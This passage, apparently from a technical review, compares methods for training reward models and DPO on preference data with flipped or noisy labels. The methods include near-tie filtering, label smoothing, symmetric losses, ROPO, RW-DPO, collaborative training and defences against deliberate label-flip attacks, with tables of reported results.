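A larger problem is that the formula averages the two factors separately, which is valid only if p and m are unrelated, but the same derivation sets p equal to σ(m). For a single pair, the squared error is then (1 − σ(m))²m², which is zero at an exact tie, peaks at a margin of about 1.3 and falls again for clear preferences. At a tie, the loss is the same whichever response the annotator chose, so this calculation gives no reason to remove ties.

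A better argument for giving near-ties less weight is that they produce the noisiest updates. Randomness in the label gives the gradient a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a tie and 0.05 at a margin of 3. However, the same p(1 − p) appears in the Fisher information, so near-ties can also be the most informative pairs.

Lin and colleagues trained reward models on between 40% and 100% of the pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They then trained a language model against each reward model and had GPT-4 compare the language model's answers with the preferred responses in the test set. The table gives the win rates for all the pairs, the best-performing random subset and the best-performing gap-filtered subset.

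| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest score gaps | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama-2 7B, with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

These are large gains, even allowing for the choice of the best subset after seeing the results. The filtered Llama-2 reward models were about as accurate on test pairs as the others, but they gave the recorded label a higher average probability. Lin and colleagues call this higher calibrated accuracy, but multiplying every reward by a constant can also raise that probability. Larger rewards also make the penalty for moving away from the reference copy relatively weaker, so some of the higher win rates may come from stronger optimisation. Repeating the experiment with rewards on a common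 scale would test this.

Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, tested a milder filter on DPO. It removes pairs that the model ranked against their labels before training and even more strongly against them afterwards, along with some of the pairs with small gaps. Removing 6% of the data raised the length-adjusted win rate by two to four points on four small models. They varied the amount removed on only one model, where the benefit peaked at 10% and then declined, which they attribute to losing informative pairs. Lin and colleagues got their best results from dropping 40% to 60%, so the best amount to remove differs between setups.

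### When dropping near-ties pays

If labels are independent draws from the Bradley–Terry model, discarding near-ties makes the estimated reward less precise. The labels aren't independent if annotators have habits, such as choosing the first or longer response when they can't decide. Many near-ties may then bias the reward in the same direction.

Let the near-ties contain i times as much information as all the other pairs, and let their combined noise be k times what it would be with independent labels. The variance of the estimated reward is proportional to 1 without the near-ties and to (1 + ki) / (1 + i)² with them. Dropping them is better only if

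k > 2 + i

Suppose each annotator labels 20 near-ties, and the annotator's habits cause a correlation of 0.1 between these labels. Then k = 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so dropping the near-ties is better than keeping them at full weight if they contain less than 0.9 times as much information as the other labels. Giving them a weight of 1/k, about 0.34, is better than either.

Two other conditions favour a low weight. If training makes many passes through the data, the model may memorise the arbitrary outcomes of near-ties. If a labelling habit biases the whole dataset in one direction, more labels won't average it out. Either problem can be more serious than the extra variance, and an audit can reveal the bias.

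### Score gaps that keep the label's direction

Lin and colleagues ignore the sign of the score gap, so a flipped label on a clear-cut pair passes the filter easily. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had kept the sign in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF in different random orders and, for each pair, averaged the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score across the models. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative average.

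The researchers sorted validation pairs by this average and asked GPT-4 to label them again. It agreed with the original label on 96% of the group with the highest averages, 54% of the group closest to zero and 16% of the lowest. They then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data:

- The lowest 20% of pairs produced models that did worse than chance on the validation set.
- The next 20% produced accuracy of about one half.
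- The rest were useful, though the top tenth overfitted and wasn't the best group.

These results distinguish harmful labels from weak ones, which a filter based on absolute gaps can't do. But they don't prove that the lowest fifth consists of flipped labels. The sorting groups together labels that contradict the general pattern, and a model trained only on that group will learn the opposite pattern even if every label records the annotator's real preference. Training on near-ties alone also doesn't test whether adding them to clear pairs improves the model.

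Wang, Zheng and colleagues also used the average gap as the margin in a margin loss. In 100 comparisons on harmful prompts, the resulting language model beat ordinary RLHF 22 times and lost 6 times, with the rest tied. Reversing the labels with the lowest averages did much better, with 66 wins and 10 losses. On summaries, where they expected less noise, the margin loss did better, with 65 wins and 25 losses against 53 and 42 for label reversal. This fits how the two methods differ, since adding a margin does not correct wrong labels.

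### Focal, bounded and other loss shapes

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, compared eight losses on a 27-billion-parameter model. These are their RewardBench averages:

| Loss | Average |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 93.8 |
| Bradley–Terry with a temperature | 93.7 |
| Focal | 93.6 |
| Focal with a penalty for near-ties | 93.4 |
| Hinge | 93.3 |
| Tempered logarithm | 92.9 |
| Squared error around a fixed margin | 92.3 |
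| Separate cross-entropy for each response | 87.6 |

The first three are too close to rank. The temperature version only divides the margin by a constant, which the model can undo by rescaling its rewards. The tempered logarithm has the form (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the model's probability for the recorded label. This is the bounded loss from classification, but with q above 1, so it reduces the influence of hard pairs even more. It scored 0.9 points below the ordinary loss.

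This is weak evidence about noisy labels, because Liu and colleagues had already cut the data from 378,000 pairs to about 80,000. That selection raised the same model's score from 92.6 to 93.8, a larger gain than any change of loss produced.

RewardBench measures only the order of responses, while the loss shape also affects the size of the margin. Setting the average push to zero gives the preference that each loss would teach if the model could fit it freely:

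| True preference | Regular | Focal, γ = 2 | Bounded, q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 60/40 | 54/46 | 79/21 |
| 80/20 | 80/20 | 63/37 | 99/1 |

The focal loss understates the strength of preferences and the bounded loss exaggerates it, even when every label reflects the annotator's real preference. With q at 1 or above, the bounded loss pushes the predicted probability of the majority's choice towards 1, however small the majority. A developer who needs meaningful probabilities should therefore keep the regular loss or correct the scale afterwards.

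### Human ratings compared with model scores

A strength rating takes annotators time and depends on how each person uses the scale, but it doesn't depend on a reward model's errors. Score gaps take little effort to obtain, but even a precise gap can still reflect those errors. Liu and colleagues found that ArmoRM, a public reward model, often scored responses from an 8-billion-parameter model above those from 70-billion-parameter models. They suspected a bias and lowered the smaller model's scores by hand.

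Which pairs have large gaps also depends on the model that scores them. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between gaps from separate reward models and gaps from DPO's implicit reward. Implicit rewards from two sizes of the same model family correlated strongly, but related models may share errors. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that the two kinds of gap often contradict each other on the same data.

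In the earlier example, flips turned a clear preference for a short, correct answer over a long, wrong one into a 49/51 split. A reward model trained on those labels would give such pairs a score gap near zero, and the Preference Difference filter would remove them as near-ties. If the flips were more common and the model had learned to score long answers higher, a filter that kept the sign of the gap would remove the correct labels.

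### Choosing a fixed weight

| What the developer has | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Strength ratings, with most flips among slight preferences | Scaled loss with mild weights |
| Strength ratings, with flips spread evenly or concentrated in strong preferences | Equal weights |
| Score gaps only | Equal weights, using the gaps to choose pairs for relabelling |
| Several annotators per pair | Soft labels that record how the votes split |

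For the first case, the audit's flip rates can help set how steep the weights should be. At a flip rate of ε, each wrong label cancels a right one, which leaves a net share of 1 − 2ε correct labels. For pairs that are otherwise alike and fairly close, weights proportional to 1 − 2ε give the highest signal-to-noise ratio. The flip rates in the first invented pattern (16%, 6% and 2%) give weights of about 1, 1.3 and 1.4. A ratio of three to one would be right only if 34% of slight preferences were flipped. The weights in HelpSteer2-Preference are therefore steeper than label errors alone are likely to justify.

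Steep weights also reduce the effective number of labels, (Σw)² / Σw², which equals the actual number when all weights are the same. For the 1,000 invented labels, the effective number is 826 with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and 498 with weights of 1, 3 and 10.

After training, the clearest sign of an excessive weight is higher accuracy on clear pairs but lower accuracy on newly labelled slight preferences. Another is a model that becomes more confident without ranking more pairs correctly, as happened with the Preference Difference filter. The developer should also check the total weight of each topic, because if annotators use "much better" mainly for mathematics and safety, the scaled loss gives those topics more influence even if their labels are no more reliable.

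## Weights and corrections when each pair has one label

Many preference datasets contain one label per pair and no strength ratings, so a developer who suspects flipped labels has only the texts, the labels and a model's predictions. With one label per pair, the developer can't detect a flip between two responses of similar quality but may still detect flips on clear-cut pairs. A loss can also account for undetected flips on average. Several of the methods put some weight on the opposite label, which lets them reverse a pair's gradient as well as shrink it. Researchers designed most of the methods for DPO, and there is less evidence on how they perform with separate reward models.

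### One flip rate for the whole dataset

Suppose every label has the same chance ε of being wrong. Write ℓ(m) for the ordinary loss −log σ(m), so that ℓ(−m) is the loss for the opposite label. Two well-known corrections combine them:

- Label smoothing (cDPO): (1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m)
- Unbiased correction (rDPO): [(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

In 2023, Eric Mitchell proposed cDPO, which uses label smoothing to train on both possible labels, with more weight on the recorded one. In 2024, Sayak Ray Chowdhury, Anush Kini and Nagarajan Natarajan proposed rDPO, which uses an unbiased correction that gives the opposite label a negative weight. Averaged over random label flips, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. Both formulas also work for a separate reward model.

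With 20% flips, the losses and pushes are:

| Margin m | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss | Corrected loss | Ordinary push | Smoothed push | Corrected push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.049 | 2.449 | 4.049 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.513 | −0.020 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.649 | −0.951 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 2.000 | −3.333 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.33 |

The logistic loss satisfies ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, so the smoothed loss is ℓ(m) + εm and the corrected loss is ℓ(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε). As the margin grows, ℓ(m) approaches zero while the second term of the corrected loss keeps falling, so the corrected loss has no lower bound. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares how strongly each loss pushes the margin up. Smoothing subtracts ε from the ordinary push, so the push reverses direction once the model gives the recorded label a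 probability above 1 − ε. The unbiased correction adds ε / (1 − 2ε), so it never stops pushing the margin up.

If labels are plentiful, the unbiased correction recovers the true preference. Random flips at a rate of ε = 20% turn a true 80/20 preference into a recorded 68/32. The correction teaches the model a preference of (recorded share − ε) / (1 − 2ε), which is (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 80%. Smoothing has the same effect as flipping another 20% of the noisy labels, so the model learns 61/39.

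When each pair has one label, the recorded share is 100% for the response that label prefers. If the network can memorise each pair, the correction's target is (1 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 133%. No probability can be that high, so the margin grows until training stops. Smoothing is biased, but its target for a memorised label is a moderate 80%.

*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested both corrections on reward models with about 3 billion parameters. The researchers flipped labels at random in three datasets and measured accuracy on held-out pairs and on RewardBench. The table shows the average of five accuracies for each loss. Two of the paper's printed averages for the ordinary loss don't match its individual scores, so those two are recalculated here. ROPO and collaborative training discard suspicious labels.

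| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 72.6 | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Label smoothing | 72.6 | 69.9 | 61.9 |
| Unbiased correction | 74.1 | 70.0 | 62.3 |
| ROPO | 73.2 | 69.7 | 57.7 |
| Collaborative training | 76.9 | 74.2 | 68.2 |

Both corrections gained about two points when 20% of labels were flipped and lost up to a point when 40% were. So even when the flips are random, correcting for a single flip rate helps a reward model only modestly.

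Real flip rates also differ between kinds of pairs. In the invented audit, 8% of labels were flipped overall, but the rate was 21% for pairs where one response was much longer and 4% for the rest. If the developer applies the unbiased correction with 8% everywhere, a true 80/20 preference becomes 71/29 in the long-response group and 83/17 in the rest.

### Symmetric losses

Some losses tolerate random flips without an estimate of ε. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study losses for which

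ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = K

for some constant K. One is the sigmoid loss, σ(−m), for which K is 1. Under random flips, the average of such a loss is

(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m) + εK

This is the clean loss, scaled down and shifted by a constant. If ε is below one half, the reward model with the lowest clean loss also has the lowest noisy loss. The logistic loss doesn't have this property, because the sum ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) changes with the margin.

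The two flip rates can differ, but randomly swapping the order of the responses makes them equal. Suppose annotators see a first and a second response, and the first is truly better in 80% of pairs. They never make a mistake on those pairs, but they choose wrongly half the time when the second response is better. Swapping the responses in a random half of all pairs, and changing the labels to match, doesn't affect the loss because each swap reverses both the margin and the label. After swapping, the better response comes first in half of the pairs, and the flip rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% whichever response is better.

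Swapping evens out flip rates that depend on a response's position, but not those that depend on its content. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who prefers GPT-4's responses to GPT-3's regardless of quality. If the two systems write in recognisably different styles, a reward model can learn that bias from the text, and swapping the order of the responses won't remove it. A symmetric loss also can't restore the preference for a short, correct answer once flips have reduced its share of the labels to 49%, because most labels then favour the wrong answer.

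Bounded losses can also distort the scale of the reward. The sigmoid loss is the bounded loss with q = 1, so it pushes a 60/40 preference towards certainty. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a broad class of losses, including the common symmetric ones, still ranks the responses correctly if most labels favour the better response in every pair. They also prove that a correct ranking is enough for the trained language model to have a higher average true reward than its reference copy. This is a weak guarantee, and it can hold even when the reward model greatly exaggerates small preferences.

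### Discarding labels that contradict the model

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to the number of pairs the developer wants to keep, and training minimises the weighted loss over both the model and the weights. Moving weight from a high-loss pair to a low-loss pair always lowers the total, so the best weights are 1 for the pairs with the lowest losses and 0 for the rest, which is low-loss selection.

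They also prove that the DPO loss separates clean and flipped pairs poorly until training is nearly complete. If 30% of labels are flipped and 60% of people prefer the better response in each pair, a clean pair is guaranteed to have a lower loss than a flipped one only once the model's predicted probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their final values. Selection usually happens well before training reaches that point.

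ROPO therefore changes the loss. Its push is proportional to

(1 − σ(m)) × (1 + α σ(m)), with α at least 1

ROPO adds α times the sigmoid loss to the ordinary loss. With α = 6 and the largest push scaled to 1, the push is 0.98 at a margin of zero and 0.60 at −3, so a label that strongly contradicts the model has less influence than a label on a pair the model scores almost equally. Liang and colleagues report that ROPO's win rate fell by at most 4% when they flipped 40% of the labels. In Zhang, Jing and colleagues' tests on reward models, however, ROPO had the lowest average at that flip rate.

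A model that screens its own data may reinforce its own mistakes. Zhang, Jing and colleagues try to avoid this with collaborative reward modeling, which trains two reward models together. In each batch, each model selects the pairs whose recorded labels it assigns the highest probability, and the other model trains on them. Each model keeps a share of pairs equal to 1 minus the estimated flip rate. Training also moves from easy pairs, which have large margins, to hard pairs, which have small ones, to keep the two models at a similar level. Apart from this fixed progression, the method is close to Co-teaching.

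Collaborative training had the highest average at every flip rate and did better than a version in which each model screened its own data. With 40% of labels flipped, it raised RewardBench accuracy from 64.4% to 74.4% for models trained on HH-RLHF, but raised accuracy on HH-RLHF's own test pairs by only about one point. A language model trained by reinforcement learning also did better with the collaboratively trained reward model. On harmful prompts, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the reference answers 55% of the time and preferred the reference answers 16% of the time. With an ordinary reward model, the figures were 40% and 21%.

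These gains don't show that near-ties should be removed. Zhang, Jing and colleagues classify pairs with an unstable loss as "ambiguous" and treat them as noise along with probable flips, although they found that people had trouble telling the two responses apart in many of these pairs. A language model trained with the most consistent half of HH-RLHF did better than one trained with all of it. The filtering removed both flips and near-ties, so the benefit could have come mostly from removing flips.

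### Matching each label with similar examples

Another way to check a label is to compare it with labels on similar text. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* does this with a method called SelectiveRM. Its results come from ratings of single responses, converted to "good" or "bad", rather than from preference pairs.

SelectiveRM first turns every prompt and response into a vector z with a frozen network. It then calculates the cost of matching the recorded label r of example i with the model's prediction r̂ for example j:

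cost = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ)

A match has a small distance if the texts are similar and the label agrees with the prediction. Optimal transport, a standard technique for moving mass between two distributions, finds the matching with the smallest total distance. Matching every example would let wrong labels influence the model, so SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of the total mass and leaves out the examples with the largest distances. The best κ was roughly 1 minus the flip rate.

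Suppose ten answers claim that silver never tarnishes, and reviewers label nine of them "bad" and one "good". The "good" label is a poor match for these answers, because the model predicts "bad" for them, and for well-rated answers on other topics, because their text is too different. It therefore has little or no influence on the next update.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, SelectiveRM lowered the mean squared error from 0.089 to 0.057, compared with 0.062 for the best competing method. Partial matching without the text comparison also reached 0.062, so most of the improvement comes from leaving examples out. The label flips were artificial, and the vectors came from a published reward model that had already learned much about response quality. A developer starting from an ordinary language model might see a smaller gain.

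The method depends on wrong labels being rarer than right ones among similar examples. If nine of the ten reviewers had believed that silver never tarnishes, the one correct label would have had the high loss. The paper states this limitation for noise that resembles systematic patterns in clean data.

### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

Xu and colleagues model the flips directly. If p is the model's probability for the recorded label and εᵢ is the flip rate for pair i, the chance of seeing that label is (1 − εᵢ)p + εᵢ(1 − p). Their loss is the negative logarithm of this chance:

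−log[(1 − εᵢ)p + εᵢ(1 − p)]

Unlike the unbiased correction, this loss has a lower bound. With a 20% flip rate it always lies between 0.22 and 1.61. Its push is the ordinary push multiplied by

(1 − 2εᵢ)p / [(1 − 2εᵢ)p + εᵢ]

At a 20% flip rate, this weight is 0.74 if the model gives the recorded label a probability of 95%, and 0.13 if that probability is 5%. The weight is zero at a flip rate of 50%. Above 50% it is negative, so the pair trains the model towards the opposite label.

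A small logistic regression estimates each pair's flip rate εᵢ from six features: the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities, and rewards. Because the differences are absolute, a gap of 300 words contributes the same amount to the estimated flip rate whether the longer response is correct or false. If annotators err only when the longer response is false, the regression can't use length alone to identify which pairs to correct.

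Training first estimates the flip rates, then alternates between updating the language model and updating the flip rates. Xu and colleagues prove that the loss leads to the correct preferences if the flip rates are right, and that the flip rates converge to the right values if the preferences are right. In practice the developer knows neither, so the method can distinguish flipped labels from honest disagreement only by relying on the assumed link between flips and features.

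Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses, with 40% of the labels deliberately flipped. Their method ranked 78.9% of test pairs correctly, compared with 66.6% for the best competing method and 65.0% for DPO's implicit reward. They generated the flips with a logistic model similar to the one used to estimate them, but the estimator could use only the length features. Before that, they had removed many near-ties by excluding pairs with similar scores.

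With the original labels and a smaller model, their method raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but the win rate hardly changed (67.0% for DPO and 66.9% for their method). The derivation also covers separate reward models, but all of these experiments used DPO.

### RW-DPO: a weight for every pair

Luo and colleagues use the same equation but replace the regression with a separate number for each pair. In RW-DPO, a reliability weight w between 0 and 1 stands for the chance that the label transmits the true preference. The chance of seeing the recorded label is then

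wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)

At w = 1 this is p, as in ordinary DPO. At w = ½ it is ½ whatever the model predicts, so the pair contributes no gradient. At w = 0 it is 1 − p, so the model trains on the pair as if the label favored the other response.

Without a further constraint, the best fit would give every contradicted label a weight of zero. RW-DPO therefore charges a penalty for low weights. With u = −log w, the penalty is

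λu − u² / (2a) for u up to aλ, and aλ² / 2 beyond that

The penalty rises steeply at first, so a mild contradiction leaves w at 1. It then levels off, so the weight of a strongly contradicted label can reach zero with a finite penalty. A developer sets λ and a by choosing two more intuitive numbers. The cut c is how far a margin must fall below zero before the weight drops, and the saturation weight e^(−aλ) is the weight below which the penalty stops rising.

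The procedure has six steps:

1. Train with ordinary DPO and set every weight to 1.
2. Calculate each pair's margin in favour of its recorded label.
3. Divide the margins by a robust estimate of their standard deviation, to get a standardised margin z for each pair. This keeps the number of flags from rising as the margins grow.
4. Keep w = 1 wherever z is zero or positive. For the other pairs, let t = tanh(|z| / 2), which runs from 0 for no contradiction to 1 for a complete one, and let s be the current slope of the penalty, λ + (log w) / a, or zero if that is negative.
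5. Set w to s(1 + t) / [2t(1 + s)], or to 1 if the formula gives more than 1.
6. Train the language model further with the new weights, and repeat from step 2.

A lower weight reduces the slope s, which lowers the weight again in the next round. The table shows this effect for a pair whose standardised margin stays at −3, using two settings from the paper.

| Round | Setting for reversing flips: c = 1, saturation 0.3 | Setting for the language model: c = 0.85, saturation 0.005 |
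|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.57 |

In the language-model setting no weight falls below ½, so RW-DPO never reverses a label there. But when a label contradicts the model, a reliability weight w of 0.57 shrinks the gradient more than a sample weight of 0.57 would. The gradient is at most 2w − 1 times its ordinary size, or about 15%, so the method nearly discards these pairs.

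Luo and colleagues first tested RW-DPO in a simulation where the margin was a weighted sum of known features, in effect a linear reward model. When only clear-cut labels were flipped, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the clean pairs, and 91% of the pairs it flagged were in fact flipped. PLC-DPO (Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed formula to estimate from each pair's margin whether the label is clean, flipped or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses. In the same test, it flagged 99% of the flips but also 15% of the clean pairs. A much simpler method, which fits a logistic regression and discards suspicious pairs, did about as well as RW-DPO. It flagged 94% of the flips, and 95% of the pairs it flagged were flipped.

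The estimated preferences were still far from perfect when any pair's label could be flipped. With random flips, RW-DPO's relative error was 0.38, compared with 0.63 for DPO and 0.16 for training on the correct labels. When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to quality, the errors were 0.53, 0.67 and 0.17. RW-DPO closed about half of the gap between DPO and training on the correct labels in the first case, and just over a quarter in the second. Luo and colleagues tuned every method on clean validation data, which a developer with one noisy label per pair may not have.

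They then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with randomly flipped labels. A separate reward model compared this model's responses with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means the two models were equally good.

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
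| cDPO | not tested | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | not tested | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO were clearly better than the other methods, even though rDPO and cDPO received the true flip rate. Neither RW-DPO nor PLC-DPO was clearly better than the other. RW-DPO had its largest lead at 30% flips, but its win rate there had a standard deviation of 2.9 points over three runs.

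RW-DPO flagged only 30% to 31% of the flipped pairs in this experiment, along with 11% to 13% of the clean pairs. Depending on the flip rate, 24% to 50% of its flags were correct. Yet its win rate stayed above 50%. PLC-DPO did as well while spreading its correction evenly over flipped and clean pairs. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added. Much of their advantage therefore seems to come from something other than finding the flips, perhaps from limiting the influence of pairs that are hard to fit.

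### When the model shares the annotators' bias

All the methods that treat a contradicting label as suspect can fail in the same way. Suppose a method assumes that 20% of labels are flips and weights each label by the probability that it is honest, according to the current model. It then trains the model again and recalculates the weights. If the flips are real, this recovers the true preference. If the labels are honest and people simply disagree, it exaggerates the majority's preference:

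| Honest preference | Preference after repeated reweighting |
|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 |
| 60/40 | 67/33 |
| 70/30 | 83/17 |
| 75/25 | 92/8 |
| 80/20 | rises towards 100/0 |

In the last row, the majority's share rises from 80% to 88%, 92% and then 94% in the first three rounds. Each round makes the minority look less plausible, which lowers its weight in the next round. The unbiased correction would reach the same end points in one step.

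The same arithmetic applies when the majority is wrong. If 70% of labels favour a long, false answer over a short, correct one, the model learns to prefer the false answer, and the loss then gives less weight to the 30% of labels that are right. The model ends up assigning the false answer an 83% probability of being preferred, instead of 70%. The developer couldn't detect this from the training loss, because the weighted loss falls as the model grows more confident.

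Training a second reward model protects against this only if the two models make different mistakes. Zhang, Jing and colleagues train both models on labels from the same annotators, so both can learn to score long answers higher. Checking labels against those of similar pairs has the same weakness, because those labels will contain the same bias.

Li and colleagues used their simulated robots to test RIME, a method that keeps labels that are plausible under the reward model and reverses those that are very implausible. With 30% random flips, a simulated cheetah trained with RIME earned an average return of 473. When the same number of flips fell on the pairs with the smallest predicted margins, the return was 182. At 40% flips, the return was 309 with random flips and 2 with small-margin flips. RIME was not the best method in 56% to 94% of the settings, depending on the task.

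SURF, which has no step for removing noise, often did worst on the cheetah task. It uses its own reward model to label extra pairs, and Li and colleagues suggest that this amplifies the annotator's errors.

Label errors that follow a pattern can do less harm than random ones, and the pattern can matter more than the number of errors. In another experiment, a small vision-language model labelled images of a cart balancing a pole and got 46% of the labels wrong. Training on its labels still worked fairly well (a return of −201) because most of the mistakes were on nearly identical images, where a wrong label does little damage. When the same share of labels was flipped at random, training failed completely (−2,237).

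These experiments had a single correct reward and no groups with different tastes, so the harm to minority opinions is expected from the arithmetic but wasn't measured. Before training again, a developer can check whether the low-weight labels have something in common. If most favour the shorter response, or come from the same few annotators, the method may be suppressing a preference instead of removing mistakes.

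### Defences against deliberate flips

An attacker can choose label flips that look plausible, so a defence that looks for suspicious labels may miss them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) instead limits the damage any label could do.

Consider DPO for a simple log-linear language model, and let v be the difference between the features of the two responses. A label contributes a gradient of −β(1 − σ(m))v, and the opposite label would contribute βσ(m)v. Flipping the label therefore changes the gradient by βv, whatever the model currently predicts. This lets the developer calculate how much each possible flip would change the gradient before training starts.

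The first method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest feature differences, where K is an upper limit on the number of flipped labels. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them small weights, with the smallest weight on the largest difference. Neither method uses the labels to set weights, so they help only because a log-linear model has to fit all the pairs with the same few hundred coefficients.

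Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of 160,000 pairs from SHP and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting model's predictions and those of a model trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest feature differences, the divergence was 0.155 for DPO, 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K. The benefit was much smaller against an attack that aimed for a particular behaviour, where Trim-K lowered the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118, with a penalty on large parameter changes in both cases.

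Trim-K makes sense when someone outside the project can alter the labels, but not as a general remedy for careless annotators, because the pairs it trims, those with large feature differences, can be the most informative in the dataset. In tests with fewer flips, the information lost through trimming, together with the bias from the penalty, could outweigh the damage from the attack. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the developer discards more good data.

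### Applying the results to a reward model

| Method | What the developer must supply | Results come from |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing and the unbiased correction | Overall flip rate | Reward models and DPO |
| Symmetric losses | No flip rate | Reward models on a small image task, and DPO-style training |
| ROPO | Share of pairs to discard | Reward models and DPO |
| Collaborative reward modeling | Overall flip rate | Reward models and DPO |
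| SelectiveRM | Share of examples to keep | Reward models trained on single-response ratings |
| Instance-dependent loss | Features that predict flips | DPO |
| RW-DPO | Cut and saturation weight | DPO and a linear simulation |
| PLC-DPO | Preset values | DPO and a linear simulation |
| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K | Upper limit on flips | DPO, mostly with a log-linear model |

RW-DPO needs only the margins, so a developer could use it on a separate reward model without changing the formulas. It may help less there, for two reasons. First, with both RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, higher win rates came with slightly lower accuracy on clean preference pairs. A language model with lower accuracy may still write better responses, but a reward model's only purpose is to rank responses correctly. Second, the weights become reliable only after the model has learned enough to contradict a bad label. A second pass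 through the data raised the share of correct flags from 17–42% to 24–50%, but developers often train reward models for only one pass.

For a reward model trained on pairs, the best direct evidence supports collaborative training, which takes roughly twice the compute. That evidence comes from one set of experiments on small models with randomly flipped labels, so a developer should compare collaborative training with the ordinary loss on newly labelled pairs before adopting it.

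The flags may be more useful for choosing which pairs to label again than for setting weights. Suppose 10% of 20,000 labels are flips, and a method finds 31% of them while flagging 11% of the clean pairs, as RW-DPO did at its best. It would flag about 2,600 pairs, of which 620 would be flips. A random sample of the same size would contain about 260. New annotators who don't see the original labels can correct many of those 620 mistakes and confirm the labels of the other 1,980 pairs, so that those pairs return to full weight.

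## Learning weights from a small trusted set

A developer can carefully relabel a few thousand pairs and use them as a trusted set to decide how much weight every other pair should get. A pair gains weight if training on it improves the reward model's predictions of the trusted labels, and loses weight if training on it worsens them. This method requires no theory of what a flipped label looks like.

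### The two-level problem

The method nests one optimisation inside another. The inner one trains the reward model's parameters θ on the noisy pairs with weights w. The outer one chooses the weights that give the trained model the lowest average loss L_T on the trusted pairs:

- Inner level: θ*(w) is the θ that minimises Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)
- Outer level: choose w, with every wᵢ at least zero, to minimise L_T(θ*(w))

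An exact solution would mean training a new reward model for every candidate set of weights. Practical methods instead estimate how L_T would change if one weight rose slightly. For a single training step with learning rate η, the answer is

∂L_T / ∂wᵢ = −η ∇L_T · ∇ℓᵢ

Increasing a pair's weight lowers the loss on the trusted set if the pair's gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of that loss.

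Suppose the reward is the sum of accuracy and length, each multiplied by a learned coefficient, and every margin is still zero. A pair's gradient then depends only on the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. Suppose also that the trusted set contains a single pair, whose chosen response is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter than the rejected one. Each training label's weight then changes in proportion to the dot product of its feature differences and the trusted pair's.

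| Training label | Accuracy, chosen minus rejected | Length, chosen minus rejected | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct answer about tarnish | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| The same pair with a flipped label | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Near-tie between two equivalent replies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long answer about necklaces | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Short answer about necklaces | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The flipped label loses weight and the correct one gains it. Because these weights depend on the label, they can correct the learned margin, which label-independent weights can't do for a model that fits each kind of pair freely. The near-tie keeps its weight. But the two necklace labels also end up with different weights, although neither annotator made a mistake. The only trusted pair happens to favour a shorter response, so annotators who prefer short answers gain influence. Adding a second trusted pair, in which the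 more accurate response is the longer one, would cancel the effect of length. The flipped label would still lose weight, and the necklace labels would keep theirs.

### Gradients through stretches of training

The single-step formula leaves out everything that happens later in training. Driss and colleagues instead differentiate the trusted loss through every optimiser update over long stretches of training. They call the resulting derivative a metagradient.

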